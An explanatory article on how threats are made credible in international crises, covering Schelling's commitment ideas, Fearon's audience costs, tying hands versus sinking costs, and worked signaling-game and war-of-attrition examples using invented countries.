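# Audience costs, tying hands and sinking costs: how threats are made credible

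## What makes a threat believable

Audience costs, tying hands and sinking costs are ideas from game theory and international relations about how a party that makes a threat can get others to believe it. Scholars developed them mainly to explain crises between states, in which one government threatens to fight or cut off trade unless another does as it asks, but they also apply to strikes, lawsuits and price wars. The party that makes the threat is called the threatener, and the party it threatens is called the target.

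A credible threat is one that the target believes the threatener would carry out. Carrying out a threat usually hurts the threatener too. Strikers lose their wages, and attacking armies lose soldiers. The economist Thomas Schelling, in *An Essay on Bargaining* (1956), distinguished two kinds of threat. Some only state what the threatener would want to do anyway, such as fight back against an attack. Others concern an act that the threatener has no incentive to perform, either before the event or after it, as when a driver threatens to bump a car that will not yield or a union threatens a costly strike over a few cents. The second kind benefits the threatener only if it never has to be carried out, and a target who understands this may well doubt it.

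Nuclear weapons made threats to defend allies harder to believe. In 1954 the American secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, announced a policy of massive retaliation, under which the United States would answer even minor aggression against its allies with general nuclear war. As Reiter (2025) recounts in *Tied Hands and the Search for Credibility*, the Soviet Union could then retaliate in kind, so a president would have to either keep the promise and bring nuclear attack on the United States or break it and abandon an ally. In *The Art of Commitment*, a chapter of his 1966 book on military threats, Schelling observed that no one doubted that federal troops would defend California, but that he had heard Frenchmen doubt that American troops would defend France.

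### Why talk alone does not settle the matter

An invented dispute shows why a threat may be doubted. Upland, an inland country, is building a dam on a river that flows into its neighbor, Marland. Upland can export its grain only through Marland's port, and Marland's prime minister threatens to close the port unless the work stops. A closure would eventually force Upland to let the water through, but it would cost Marland $300 million in lost fees and wages. If the water is worth $500 million to Marland's government, the government gains by closing the port and will do so if it must. If the water is worth only $100 million, closing the port would leave the government $200 million worse off than giving up the river.

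Resolve is the willingness to carry out a threat, or to fight, rather than give way. Marland's government is resolved if it values the water at $500 million and unresolved if it values it at $100 million. Upland doesn't know which figure is correct. Marland's ministers know how badly their farmers need the river and how long the cabinet would hold together with the docks idle, but Upland's ministers can only estimate. Game theorists use the term "private information" for knowledge that one side has and the other lacks.

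Upland could not learn how much Marland needs the water just by asking. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon, explains why asking fails in disputes that can lead to war. Suppose Upland decided to believe whatever Marland told it. An unresolved government would then claim to need the water desperately, because the claim alone would win it the river. A resolved government would truthfully make the same claim, so Upland would learn nothing from it. Fearon proved more generally that if an announcement has no effect on either side's payoffs, the other side will make the same demand whatever it hears, and the risk of war will be the same as if nothing had been said. He allowed one exception, for parties that meet in similar disputes often enough to build a reputation. *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (Yoder, 2026) treats such exaggeration as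 the defining feature of bargaining by threat, in which each state tries to gain leverage by overstating how far apart the two sides' goals are.

A threat is a bluff if the threatener would back down when tested, and the possibility of bluffs hurts honest threateners most. Fearon's example is the crisis that led to the First World War. On July 21, 1914, Russia's foreign minister told the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate Austrian threats or military measures against Serbia. He meant it, but the warning had little effect in Berlin. Three days earlier, the German secretary of state, Jagow, had advised his ambassador in London that "there is certain to be some blustering in St. Petersburg." The German chancellor, Bethmann Hollweg, worried that Britain and France thought German mobilization was a bluff and were bluffing in response.

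A resolved threatener therefore needs to do something that an unresolved one would not. Such an action is called a costly signal, and it conveys resolve only if its cost is more than an unresolved government would accept but no more than a resolved one would. If Marland took out a million dollars' worth of newspaper advertisements about its determination, Upland would learn almost nothing, since an unresolved government would also pay a million dollars for a river worth a hundred million. Even a well-chosen signal does not remove the danger, and Fearon points out that it can add to it, because some of the actions that best distinguish resolved governments themselves create a real risk of war.

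### Burning the bridge

A costly signal gives evidence of a party's incentives, whereas Schelling had earlier asked how a party might change its incentives. His idea was that the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, a short recollection of the work, he said that he hit on this idea in graduate school while reading reviews of the founding book of game theory rather than the book itself.

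Schelling's best-known illustration is an army with a bridge behind it. If the enemy expects the defenders to consider their long-run interest at the last moment and retreat across the bridge, he has good reason to keep advancing. If the defenders burn the bridge, they can only resist, and only the enemy can still avoid a fight. Schelling found the principle in Xenophon, the Greek commander, who placed his men with their backs to an impassable ravine when he wanted to deter an attack and left his enemies a way out when he was the one attacking.

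Marland could use a law to give up its option of backing down. Its parliament might pass a law that shuts the port automatically on the day the dam's gates close, and then adjourn until after that date. Schelling described American trade negotiators in a similar position. A law fixed their terms, and the other side could see that Congress would not reconvene in time to change it.

The device works only if the threatener cannot undo it and the target can see it. Schelling gives the example of a man who would pay up to $20,000 for a house but wants it for $16,000. He makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price now leaves him worse off than walking away, so a seller who knows of the bet must take $16,000 or lose the sale. But the seller can offer the third party a small sum to cancel the bet, pointing out that otherwise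 the house will sell for $16,000 and the third party will collect nothing. If the seller never hears of the bet, the buyer has only given up his freedom to raise his offer.

### Tying hands and sinking costs

Most threateners cannot make retreat impossible, but they can make it costly, and they can spend money to show that they mean the threat. *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (Fearon 1997) turned this difference into the standard division of costly signals. Tying hands means creating a cost that falls only if the threatener later backs down. Sinking costs means paying a cost up front that is lost whatever happens next. Many writers use the older metaphors of burning bridges and burning money for the same pair.

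Suppose that Marland sinks costs by closing the port for a few weeks as a drill, at a price of $120 million. An unresolved government would never do this, because the water is worth only $100 million to it and it would lose money even if Upland gave in the next day. A resolved government would still be $380 million ahead if Upland gave in. Alternatively, the prime minister could tie her hands by vowing on television to close the port if the dam goes up, knowing that breaking the vow would do her political damage equivalent to, say, $250 million. Marland bears the cost of the drill at the start, whatever Upland does, while the prime minister suffers the political damage only later, and only if she breaks her vow.

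| What happens | Sinking costs (the drill) | Tying hands (the vow) |
|---|---|---|
| Upland stops building | Marland has already paid $120 million | No one pays anything |
| Upland builds and Marland closes the port | Marland has already paid $120 million, and now pays for the closure | Marland pays for the closure only |
| Upland builds and Marland backs down | Marland has already paid $120 million | The prime minister pays the equivalent of $250 million |

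The vow looks like the better choice, since it costs the threatener nothing if the threat succeeds. Fearon concluded that leaders do better on average by tying hands, though this creates a greater risk of war. The risk is greater because a vow changes the threatener's later choice. Money spent on the drill is gone whether or not the port closes, so once the dam goes up, the comparison between closing and retreating is the same as before. After a vow, an unresolved prime minister who would lose $200 million by closing the port would lose $250 million by retreating, so she closes it. She is in a state of lock-in, in which backing down costs more than carrying out the threat.

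A weaker tie can work by revealing resolve. If breaking the vow would cost only $150 million, an unresolved prime minister would still retreat when tested. If she also thinks there is an even chance that Upland will build regardless, making the vow gives her equal chances of gaining $100 million and losing $150 million, so she does better to stay quiet. A resolved prime minister can make the vow safely, so Upland can take it as proof of her resolve. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a very large penalty for retreat, which creates resolve where there was none, from a moderate one, which reveals resolve that already exists. Tying hands can therefore be either commitment or signaling, depending on the strength of the tie. This complicates the common shorthand, used by Martin (2010) in *International Institutions*, that tying hands is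 commitment and sinking costs is signaling.

Few real actions only sink costs or only tie hands. Fearon thought there were few pure cases of sinking costs, as *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek 2020) notes. Mobilizing troops is the usual example, because the money spent can't be recovered. But Slantchev, a political scientist who works on military coercion, argues that military moves also tie hands, and mobilization is the clearest instance because it improves the state's chances of winning and so makes fighting more attractive. Marland would do both if it spent its $120 million on inspection posts that made a closure cheaper to enforce. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, NATO put about 40,000 troops under its command in the eastern part of the alliance, which its secretary general called "a very clear message to Moscow." Keeping them there costs money every month, and their presence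 also makes it harder for NATO governments to stand aside if an attack comes.

Quek identifies two further types of cost, based on when the threatener incurs a cost and whether it depends on the threatener's later conduct. Installment costs, such as the upkeep of a foreign base, come in the future whatever the threatener does. The threatener incurs reducible costs at once and can recover part of them by carrying out the threat.

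Reiter argues that leaders mostly avoid tying their hands so that they can stay out of a war that turns out to be the wrong one, and that they prefer to sink costs when they want to look serious. Schelling thought the small American garrison in West Berlin did tie the United States' hands, because although the soldiers could not stop the Soviet army, their deaths would have forced the country to fight on. Reiter denies that Truman, Eisenhower or Kennedy sent troops to Europe for that purpose. The troops might have had the effect Schelling described even if no president intended it, so both claims could be true.

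### The audience cost

The drill and the vow also differ in who bears the loss. Marland as a country pays for the drill, but the prime minister herself would lose votes, her party's loyalty and perhaps her office if she broke the vow. An audience cost is the loss a leader suffers, usually at home, for making a public threat and then backing down. The term comes from *Domestic Political Audiences and the Escalation of International Disputes* (Fearon 1994), which models a crisis in which this loss grows as the public confrontation goes on. In 1956, Schelling had already described the tactic of national representatives making public statements to stir up opinion that will permit no concessions.

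The audience cost is only the extra punishment a leader brings on herself by having made the threat, and only this extra part can tie her hands. Marland's farmers would be angry about the river drying up even if their prime minister had never mentioned the port, so that anger is not part of the audience cost. Audience costs also require someone who can punish the leader. A ruler who is perfectly secure at home has no domestic audience costs, and Fearon notes that such a ruler must instead stake an international reputation, pay for mobilization, or accept the losses of limited fighting.

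For an audience cost to get Marland its water, five things have to hold together. Later sections test them one by one.

1. The threat is public. Schelling insisted that outsiders must be able to learn both the opening position and the final outcome. A warning that the prime minister whispers to Upland's ambassador gives her voters nothing to hold against her, and neither does a retreat that no one can recognize as one.
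2. An audience would punish retreat. People at home must dislike the climb-down and must be able to act on their dislike. *Autocratic Audience Costs*, a study of leaders outside democracies, lists among the conditions that domestic groups can and will coordinate against the leader and that they view backing down negatively. Neither condition requires elections.
3. The leader expects the punishment. The cost does its work through her forecast of it. If she believes that voters will have forgotten the vow by spring, she is free to break it, even if she is wrong about them.
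4. The target knows all this. Upland's ministers must hear the vow and understand Marland's politics well enough to see what breaking it would do to her. Foreign governments often misread each other on much simpler matters. In 1950 China tried to warn the United States that it would fight rather than let American forces occupy all of North Korea, and Schelling could not say whether the Americans missed the message, misunderstood it or disbelieved it.
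5. The target gives way. Upland may believe every word and build the dam anyway, because it values the electricity more than its grain exports or because its own leader has made a vow too.

The links fail in different ways. If the threat is not public, or no one would punish a retreat, or the prime minister expects no punishment, she is free to retreat and has made a weak threat. If the threat is public and she rightly expects to be punished for retreating, but Upland misreads her or builds regardless, she is bound and has gained nothing. Schelling imagined two people bargaining by letter, each able to make an offer that becomes binding when signed. Each may sign before the other's letter arrives, which commits them both to incompatible terms.

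## Tying hands and sinking costs in one model

The comparison between Marland's drill and its prime minister's vow left out Upland's decision, which depends on what it concludes from the signal. An unresolved prime minister will choose her signal with Upland's reaction in mind. A signaling game models both decisions together. Sawada and colleagues use a simplified version of the game in Fearon's 1997 article, in which sinking costs and tying hands follow the same steps and differ only in when the threatener bears the cost.

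Their subject is deterrence, in which the threatener already holds something and threatens to fight if the target tries to take it. Marland, by contrast, wanted Upland to stop something it was already doing. One example of deterrence is an island that the threatener garrisons and a neighboring state claims.

### The game

The game runs in four steps.

1. Chance settles how much the prize is worth to each side, and each side learns only its own value.
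2. The threatener chooses the size of its signal, which may be zero.
3. The target sees the signal and decides whether to challenge, that is, to try to take the prize. If it does not, the threatener keeps the prize and the game ends.
4. If the target challenges, the threatener either backs down and loses the prize or fights. In a war both sides pay a cost and the winner takes the prize.

Seven quantities describe the situation. Their values come from an illustration by Sawada and colleagues, who let the starting odds of resolve vary. This example uses even odds to keep the arithmetic simple. The units are arbitrary.

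| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| ω | What the prize is worth to the threatener | 3 if resolved, 0.8 if unresolved |
| v | What the prize is worth to the target | Anything from 0 to 2.5, all equally likely |
| p | The chance that the threatener wins a war | 0.6 |
| c | What a war costs the threatener | 1.5 |
| k | What a war costs the target | 0.4 |
| s | The size of the signal | The threatener chooses it |
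| μ | The probability, in the target's eyes, that the threatener is resolved | 0.5 before any signal |

Both sides know p, c and k, the two possible values of ω, the range of v and the starting odds. Only the threatener knows the true value of ω, and only the target knows v.

| What happens | Target gets | Threatener gets, sinking costs | Threatener gets, tying hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target does not challenge | 0 | ω − s | ω |
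| Target challenges, threatener fights | (1 − p)v − k | pω − c − s | pω − c |
| Target challenges, threatener backs down | v | −s | −s |

As with the drill and the vow, the two signals cost the threatener the same amount if it backs down and different amounts if it doesn't. The game treats the threatener as a single party, so it measures a leader's lost votes and the value of the island in the same units. The target cannot send a signal of its own and faces no penalty for staying away.

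### Solving it from the last move

Such a game is solved backward, starting from the last decision. If the target challenges, a resolved threatener expects 0.6 × 3 − 1.5 = 0.3 from war and 0 from backing down, so it fights. An unresolved threatener expects 0.6 × 0.8 − 1.5 = −1.02 from war, so it backs down. Sawada and colleagues consider only situations like this one. If both types would fight anyway, neither needs a signal, and if neither would fight, spending money would reveal nothing useful.

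A target that challenges an unresolved threatener wins the prize, which is worth v to it. Challenging a resolved threatener means war, worth 0.4v − 0.4 to the target, which is a loss whenever v is below 1. Since v is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2.5, a threatener that the target knows to be resolved deters 1 ÷ 2.5 = 40% of targets. The other 60% value the prize enough to fight for it, so no signal will deter them.

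The target is usually unsure, so its expected gain from a challenge is μ times the war payoff plus (1 − μ) times v, which simplifies to v(1 − μp) − μk. It challenges if v is greater than μk ÷ (1 − μp). When μ is 0.5, that threshold is 0.2 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.29, and only 11.4% of targets fall below it.

Without signals, a resolved threatener keeps the island against 11.4% of targets and fights the rest, for an average payoff of 0.114 × 3 + 0.886 × 0.3 = 0.61. An unresolved one gets 0.114 × 0.8 = 0.09. War breaks out whenever a resolved threatener meets a target that challenges, which happens with probability 0.5 × 0.886 = 0.44. If the target could see the threatener's resolve, a resolved threatener would instead get 0.4 × 3 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 1.38, so it has a good deal to gain from proving its resolve.

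### Paying up front

Suppose that the threatener can visibly spend money before the target decides, and that the target takes the spending as proof of resolve. An unresolved threatener that copied the spending would keep the prize against 40% of targets and back down against the others, which is worth 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 before the cost of the signal. A signal that costs 0.32 cancels this gain. Unresolved threateners would copy a cheaper signal, and resolved threateners have no reason to spend more.

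A resolved threatener is willing to spend this much because it gains more from deterrence. Each time a target stays away, a resolved threatener keeps a prize worth 3 instead of getting 0.3 from a war, a gain of 2.7, while an unresolved threatener gains only 0.8. Once targets expect resolved threateners to spend, they see any threatener that doesn't spend as weak and always challenge it. Spending therefore raises the share of deterred targets from zero to 40%, which is worth 0.4 × 2.7 = 1.08 to a resolved threatener and 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32 to an unresolved one. Only a resolved threatener would spend an amount between 0.32 and 1.08, and Sawada and colleagues show that threateners will settle on the lowest such amount.

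The result is a separating outcome, in which resolved and unresolved threateners act differently. (In a pooling outcome they act alike, and the target learns nothing.) The resolved threatener gets 1.38 − 0.32 = 1.06. The unresolved one spends nothing, loses the island and gets 0, slightly less than the 0.09 it could expect when nobody signaled. The risk of war falls to 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30, because war now occurs only between a resolved threatener and a target that nothing would deter.

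### Staking a penalty

The threatener could instead make a public vow and suffer a penalty s if it backs down. An unresolved threatener that copies the vow again keeps a prize worth 0.8 against 40% of targets, but backs down and suffers the penalty against the other 60%. Its expected gain from copying is 0.4 × 0.8 − 0.6 × s, which is zero when s is about 0.53.

The penalty has to be larger than the sunk cost because a bluffer incurs it only when a target calls the bluff. With a penalty of 0.32, a bluffer would lose 0.19 on average and still come out 0.13 ahead. If F is the share of targets that a threatener of known resolve deters, the sunk cost has to be F × 0.8 and the penalty F ÷ (1 − F) × 0.8. The penalty rises quickly with F, from 0.2 when F is 20% to 0.53 when F is 40%, because bluffing is more tempting when it works more often. Once F passes about 56%, an unresolved threatener would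 rather stake so much that it locks itself into fighting.

Although the penalty has to be bigger, nobody incurs it, because the resolved threatener fights when challenged and the unresolved one never makes the vow. The resolved threatener therefore keeps the full 1.38, compared with the 1.06 it gets when it has to spend 0.32 on the signal. The risk of war is 0.30 with either signal, because the target learns the same thing from both.

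### When the penalty has a ceiling

So far we have assumed that the threatener could make the penalty for backing down as large as it liked. A real leader may not be able to, because voters don't care enough about the island or will forget the vow. Sawada and colleagues think limited penalties may be more realistic, since much of the research on past crises finds that leaders can rarely create large ones.

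Suppose that the penalty can't exceed 0.2. If only resolved threateners made the vow, an unresolved one could copy it and gain 0.4 × 0.8 − 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.20, so some will copy it. They won't all do so, because then targets would learn nothing from the vow, only 11.4% of them would stay away, and copying it would lose an unresolved threatener 0.09 on average. Instead, unresolved threateners bluff just often enough that bluffing brings no gain on average.

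Of 100 hypothetical crises, 50 have a resolved threatener and 50 have an unresolved one. All 50 resolved threateners make the vow, as do 20 (40%) of the unresolved ones. The other 30 stay quiet and lose the island.

The target knows these proportions, so when it hears a vow it puts the chance of resolve at 50 in 70, or 5 in 7. A target that values the island at 0.5 gains 0.5 if the vow is a bluff and loses 0.2 if it is real, because war is worth 0.4 × 0.5 − 0.4 = −0.2 to it. Two chances in seven of gaining 0.5 exactly balance five chances in seven of losing 0.2, so it is indifferent between challenging and staying away. Targets that value the island at more than 0.5 challenge, and they make up 80% of all targets. The other 20% stay away, half as many as before.

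Bluffers also break even on average. Of the 20 who bluff, 4 keep an island worth 0.8 and 16 back down and lose 0.2, so gains and losses both total 3.2. An unresolved threatener therefore does equally well by bluffing or keeping quiet, and has no reason to switch.

Of the 50 resolved threateners, 40 now face a challenge and fight, compared with 30 when the penalty was large enough, so the risk of war rises from 0.30 to 0.40. The ten extra wars are all between resolved threateners and targets that value the island at between 0.5 and 1, which would have stayed away had they been sure the threatener was resolved. The 16 public retreats are also new, since nobody who made a vow broke it when the penalty was large enough.

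A lower ceiling makes things worse up to a point. At 0.1, the penalty is too small to discourage any unresolved threatener, so all 50 of them make the vow, and the outcome is pooling, in which the target learns nothing. The risk of war returns to 0.44, yet bluffers whom the target tests still suffer the penalty. Averaged over both types, threateners do worse than they would if nobody could signal. If the ceiling fell further, to 0.01, the vow would be just as uninformative, but the penalty for breaking it would be almost zero, and the average payoff would rise again. Sawada and colleagues conclude more generally that being able to create somewhat larger audience costs can hurt a threatener.

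| Signal available | Targets deterred by a threatener that uses it | Resolved threatener's payoff | Unresolved threatener's payoff | Average payoff | Risk of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11% | 0.61 | 0.09 | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| Sunk cost of 0.32 | 40% | 1.06 | 0 | 0.53 | 0.30 |
| Penalty of 0.53 | 40% | 1.38 | 0 | 0.69 | 0.30 |
| Penalty of at most 0.2 | 20% | 0.84 | 0 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| Penalty of at most 0.1 | 11% | 0.61 | Almost 0 | 0.31 | 0.44 |

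With a ceiling of 0.2, sinking costs has an average payoff of 0.53, compared with 0.42 for tying hands. The two are equal at a ceiling of about 0.31. Below that, the better signal depends on how common resolved threateners are. With a ceiling of 0.2, tying hands is better only if the chance that the threatener is resolved is above roughly 85%. Fewer vows are then bluffs, so a vow deters about 28% of targets instead of 20%. Only about one threatener in nine incurs the penalty, whereas 85% would have to incur the sunk cost.

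This comparison favors sinking costs because it limits what a threatener can stake but not what it can spend. Suppose that spending can't exceed 0.2 either. An unresolved threatener breaks even on a sunk cost of 0.2 if it deters 25% of targets, and by the same steps as before, 24% of unresolved threateners would spend the money and then back down. The resolved threatener would get 0.78, compared with 0.84 from the capped vow. The risk of war would be 0.375, a little lower than with the vow. So sinking costs works better than tying hands for a threatener that has money but little to lose by retreating. A state that could commit itself in advance to a rule for when to spend would need much less money.

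### Fearon's two results

The two main findings of Fearon's 1997 game are that leaders never bluff with either kind of signal and that tying hands leaves them better off on average than sinking costs, but with a greater risk of war. Not bluffing here means that leaders do not spend money or accept a penalty for backing down and then fail to respond to a challenge.

The island example matches his result on payoffs as long as the penalty has no ceiling, with 0.69 for tying hands and 0.53 for sinking costs. It does not reproduce his result that tying hands carries a greater risk of war, since the risk is 0.30 for both signals. When large penalties are available, tying hands causes more wars only if some unresolved threateners lock themselves into fighting, and with these numbers they would rather give up the island. When the penalty has a ceiling, tying hands does cause more wars, but this is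 because targets test threateners they suspect of bluffing.

The finding that leaders never bluff is harder to reconcile with experience. Fearon called it a puzzle that the reasoning that rules out bluffing in his game does not apply in all real cases. That reasoning works like bidding. Suppose that resolved and unresolved threateners all stake a penalty of 0.2 for backing down, and one of them stakes 0.3 instead. A resolved threatener loses nothing by raising its stake, because it will never back down, but an unresolved one loses more each time a target calls its bluff. The target should therefore read the higher stake as a sign of resolve, which gives every resolved threatener a reason to raise. Unresolved threateners must then follow or drop out, and all of them have dropped out by the time the stake reaches 0.53.

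In Fearon's game, as Quek sets it out, the threatener may choose a signal of any size from zero upward, so the bidding can continue until no unresolved threatener bluffs. A ceiling of 0.2 stops it while 40% of the unresolved threateners are still bidding. Whether leaders never bluff or bluff often therefore depends on how much they can put at stake, which the game doesn't determine. Fearon's threateners also have a whole range of possible values for the prize rather than just two, but this doesn't explain the absence of bluffing, which also disappears from the two-value game when the penalty has no ceiling.

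The target also has to draw the right conclusion from a signal it didn't expect. If it dismisses every unusually strong vow as bluster, a resolved threatener gains nothing by raising its stake, and bluffers can keep making the same vows as resolved threateners. Sawada and colleagues exclude this possibility with the D1 criterion, a standard rule that requires the target to attribute an unexpected signal to the type of threatener that would gain from sending it under a wider range of the target's responses.

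The case without signals illustrates the rule. Suppose that nobody ever spends money and 11.4% of targets stay away, and then one threatener unexpectedly spends 0.2. An unresolved threatener would gain from this only if it raised the deterred share above 36%, because each target that stays away is worth just 0.8 to it. A resolved threatener would gain at any share above 19%. The target should conclude that the spender is resolved, so resolved threateners will start to spend and the outcome without signals will not last. This inference is demanding, because a foreign ministry has to recognize the signal as unusual, know what it cost the other government, and have a fair idea of what the island is worth to each type.

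Fearon's signals are also pure, meaning that they can change what the target believes about the threatener but not the target's prospects in a war. Military mobilization sinks costs and also ties hands, because it improves the threatener's chances of winning. In *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, Slantchev (2005) modeled signals that have both effects and found that bluffing is then possible in equilibrium. Bluffing can therefore occur even without a ceiling on penalties, and Slantchev's mechanism may matter more in practice, since governments that want to look serious often move troops.

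### Do audience costs have to be large?

In the island example, a penalty of 0.2 lowers the risk of war from 0.44, the risk when nobody can signal, to 0.40, though a larger penalty lowers it further. A penalty of 0.1 does not reduce the risk at all. This fits the impression from earlier theory that audience costs must be very large to matter.

Tarar and Leventoğlu (2013), in *Limited Audience Costs in International Crises*, disputed that impression. In their richer model, the two sides bargain, and audience costs can reduce the risk of war even when they are too small to commit an otherwise unwilling side to fight. This effect comes from bargaining leverage rather than from revealing resolve. A leader who would face a penalty for settling below her public demand has a reason to turn down offers she would otherwise accept, and a target that wants to avoid war has a reason to offer more. The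 bet made by Schelling's house buyer worked the same way, bringing the price down without telling the seller anything new about how much the buyer liked the house.

This effect cannot arise in the island game, because the target can only try to take the whole island or leave it alone. If the two sides could split the fishing rights, a penalty of 0.1 might still help the threatener even though it is too small to expose a bluff. The better game for a given dispute depends on whether the thing in dispute can be divided. Tarar and Leventoğlu argue that their mechanism is consistent with several prominent historical crises.

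## Audience costs that grow as a public crisis goes on

In the island game, the threatener chose its penalty once and the target answered once. Real crises can last for months, and a retreat that few people would have noticed on the first day may end a leader's career by the fiftieth. In his 1994 article on audience costs, Fearon analyzes which side will give way as the penalty for retreat grows.

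### A contest of waiting

Fearon treated a crisis as a war of attrition, a contest in which two rivals want the same prize, either can give up at any moment, and the one that lasts longer wins. In the standard version, which the economist Jeremy Bulow sets out in his lecture notes, both rivals suffer losses for as long as they stay in. In Fearon's version, waiting harms only the side that eventually backs down, and the harm is greater the longer the public confrontation has lasted.

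At each moment, each leader can attack, back down or wait, so each side both makes threats and faces them. If one side backs down, the other takes the prize and the leader who backed down suffers the audience cost. If either side attacks, both suffer the losses of war. Each leader knows how much her own side would lose in a war but can only estimate the other side's losses. A leader is resolved if her loss from war would be small.

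Suppose that Marland and Upland both claim a mining valley on their border. The figures here are invented. The valley is worth 100 points to each side. War would cost each side between 0 and 150 points, with every value equally likely. Marland's newspapers follow the dispute closely, so the penalty its prime minister would face for backing down grows by 10 points a week. The penalty for Upland's president grows by only 5 points a week.

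If each leader knew what war would cost the other, there would be no drawn-out crisis. Suppose war would cost each side 60. After six weeks, retreat would cost the prime minister as much as war, and from then on she would rather fight. The president doesn't reach that point until week twelve. He knows he will have to give way by week six and that waiting would only raise his audience costs, so he gives way on the first day. Özyurt (2014), in *Audience Costs and Reputation in Crisis Bargaining*, proves that this is the only reasonable outcome when neither side has private information.

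### The horizon

When neither leader knows how much the other would lose from war, each can hope that the other will back down first. Fearon showed that the crisis then has a horizon, a time after which neither side would back down. In the example, the horizon is week ten. By then the prime minister would lose 100 points by retreating, so she prefers war if she would lose less than that by fighting, which has a two-in-three chance. The president would lose 50 by retreating, so the chance that he prefers war is only one in three. Leaders who would lose more from war than from retreating at week ten have backed down before then. Those who remain have reached lock-in, and if both sides remain, they fight.

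Unresolved leaders back down at various points in a crisis, while resolved leaders never do, so the longer a leader stands firm, the more likely she is to be resolved.

| Time | Cost of backing down (Marland / Upland) | Chance that a leader still standing firm will never back down (Marland / Upland) |
|---|---|---|
| Before the crisis | 0 / 0 | 67% / 33% |
| Just after it becomes public | 0 / 0 | 67% / 50% |
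| Week 2 | 20 / 10 | 73% / 60% |
| Week 5 | 50 / 25 | 83% / 75% |
| Week 10 | 100 / 50 | 100% / 100% |

In the island game, a single large vow separated the two types at once. Here the separation takes ten weeks, and by the end each leader knows whether the other prefers war to backing down.

### Why the side with faster-rising costs retreats less

A prime minister who will eventually back down could do so today, so she must have a reason to wait. Waiting another week adds 10 points to her audience cost if she then retreats, but Upland might give way during that week, which would win her the valley and spare her the audience cost. If the chance of that were too small to make up for the 10 points, every unresolved prime minister would back down immediately. If it were more than enough, none of them would back down that week. Unresolved leaders back down at different times only if the expected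 gain from waiting equals the added audience cost.

Let v be the value of the prize, r the weekly rise in a leader's audience cost, and t the number of weeks that have passed. The gain from a rival's retreat is v + rt, so the two sides balance when

rival's chance of quitting per week = r ÷ (v + rt).

The r in this formula is the waiting leader's, so each side's rate of retreat depends on how fast the other side's audience cost rises. At first, Upland backs down at a rate of about 10% a week because Marland's cost rises by 10 a week, and Marland backs down at about 5% a week because Upland's cost rises by 5. Both rates fall over time because each leader has more to gain from the other's retreat. Over ten weeks, half of the Upland presidents who entered the crisis back down, compared with a third of the Marland prime ministers.

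These rates also explain what happens on the first day. Two-thirds of Upland's presidents would rather retreat than fight at week ten, so they must all have backed down by then, but the steady rate of retreat removes only half of those who stay past the first day. The rest must back down at the start. A third of all presidents give up the valley as soon as the dispute becomes public, another third back down over the next ten weeks, and the last third never do. No Marland prime minister backs down on the first day, because the third who do so over ten weeks are exactly those who would rather retreat than fight. The horizon falls at week ten because these two groups match.

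Out of 100 such crises, Upland backs down in about 62, Marland backs down in 16, and 22 end in war. If both sides' audience costs rose twice as fast, these proportions would stay the same, but the crises would end in half the time. This is why Fearon expected crises between two states with strong domestic audiences to involve fewer steps of escalation.

A leader therefore gains from having an audience that would punish her. An unresolved prime minister in Marland expects to gain 33 points on average, while an unresolved president in Upland expects to gain nothing. Fearon concluded that both democratic and authoritarian leaders would want to be able to generate large audience costs.

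Crisman-Cox and Gibilisco, in *Audience Costs and the Dynamics of War and Peace* (2018), estimated audience costs by fitting a game of crisis escalation to countries' behavior. They found that higher costs encourage a country to start disputes, because it can then stand firm and make its opponents back down. Unlike Fearon's model of a single crisis, their game continues after a crisis ends, and a country may accept a large audience cost today only if it expects the resulting peace to last. They built audience costs into the game the way Fearon did, so their results show how such costs would affect behavior and are weaker evidence that leaders face them.

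### Why known military strength does not decide it

The formula for the rate of retreat doesn't include what a side would lose in a war. Suppose everyone learns that Upland's army is in poor shape, so that Upland could lose anything up to 300 points in a war instead of 150. Only one president in six would now rather fight than retreat at week ten. Half of the presidents who enter the crisis still back down later, because the steady rate of retreat depends on the value of the valley and on Marland's audience cost, and neither has changed. But two-thirds of presidents now give up the valley on the first day, instead of one-third.

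Upland's weakness therefore affects whether it contests the valley. A president who contests it despite a weak army is more likely to be one who would suffer little from war, which offsets the army's visible weakness. Fearon's companion article, *Signaling versus the Balance of Power and Interests* (1994), uses a similar model to revise the conventional view that military threats work better when the balance of power favors the threatener.

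Fearon claims that known strength has no direct effect once a crisis has begun. It can still have an indirect effect by moving the horizon. If war would cost Upland at most 75 points, the horizon would come at about week eight, and 23% of Marland's prime ministers would give way on the first day. Of the leaders who remained, 29% of Marland's and 45% of Upland's would back down later. The side with faster-rising audience costs would still be less likely to retreat during the crisis, but it would no longer always stand firm at the start.

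### The conjecture about democracies

Fearon suggested that audience costs rise faster in democracies because their leaders answer to stronger domestic audiences. This does not follow from his mathematical model, and he called it a "plausible working hypothesis." If it is right, democracies should back down less often than authoritarian states and signal their intentions more clearly. Fearon thought this might also ease the security dilemma between democracies, in which steps one state takes to protect itself frighten another.

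The model and the conjecture about democracies can each be wrong independently of the other. The evidence on the conjecture is mixed, and Slantchev (2012), in *Audience Cost Theory and Its Audiences*, objects to critics who treat the conjecture's weakness as a refutation of the theory. The model applies equally to an authoritarian leader who can stir up a public that would punish him for retreating.

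### When faster-rising costs are a handicap

Özyurt kept the moves and payoffs of Fearon's game but changed what the two sides are uncertain about. In Fearon's game, neither side knows how much the other would lose from war. In Özyurt's, both know this, but neither knows whether the other would ever back down. Some leaders are resolved in a stricter sense than before and will never back down, perhaps because they are certain that no one at home would accept it. Unresolved leaders are willing to back down, but they can wait and hope the other side believes they are resolved.

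Unresolved leaders back down at the same rates as in Fearon's game, and therefore faster in Upland than in Marland. This now helps Upland, because a president who is still standing firm after a few weeks is more likely to be resolved than a prime minister who has waited just as long.

The outcome depends on whether Marland would reach lock-in before Upland had stood firm long enough to remove all doubt about its resolve. Once Marland is locked in, an unresolved president of Upland has no reason to hold out, and the same is true of an unresolved prime minister of Marland once no doubt remains about Upland's resolve. The leader who would lose this race knows it from the start and may give way on the first day.

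The table keeps the valley at 100 points and the weekly rises at 10 and 5.

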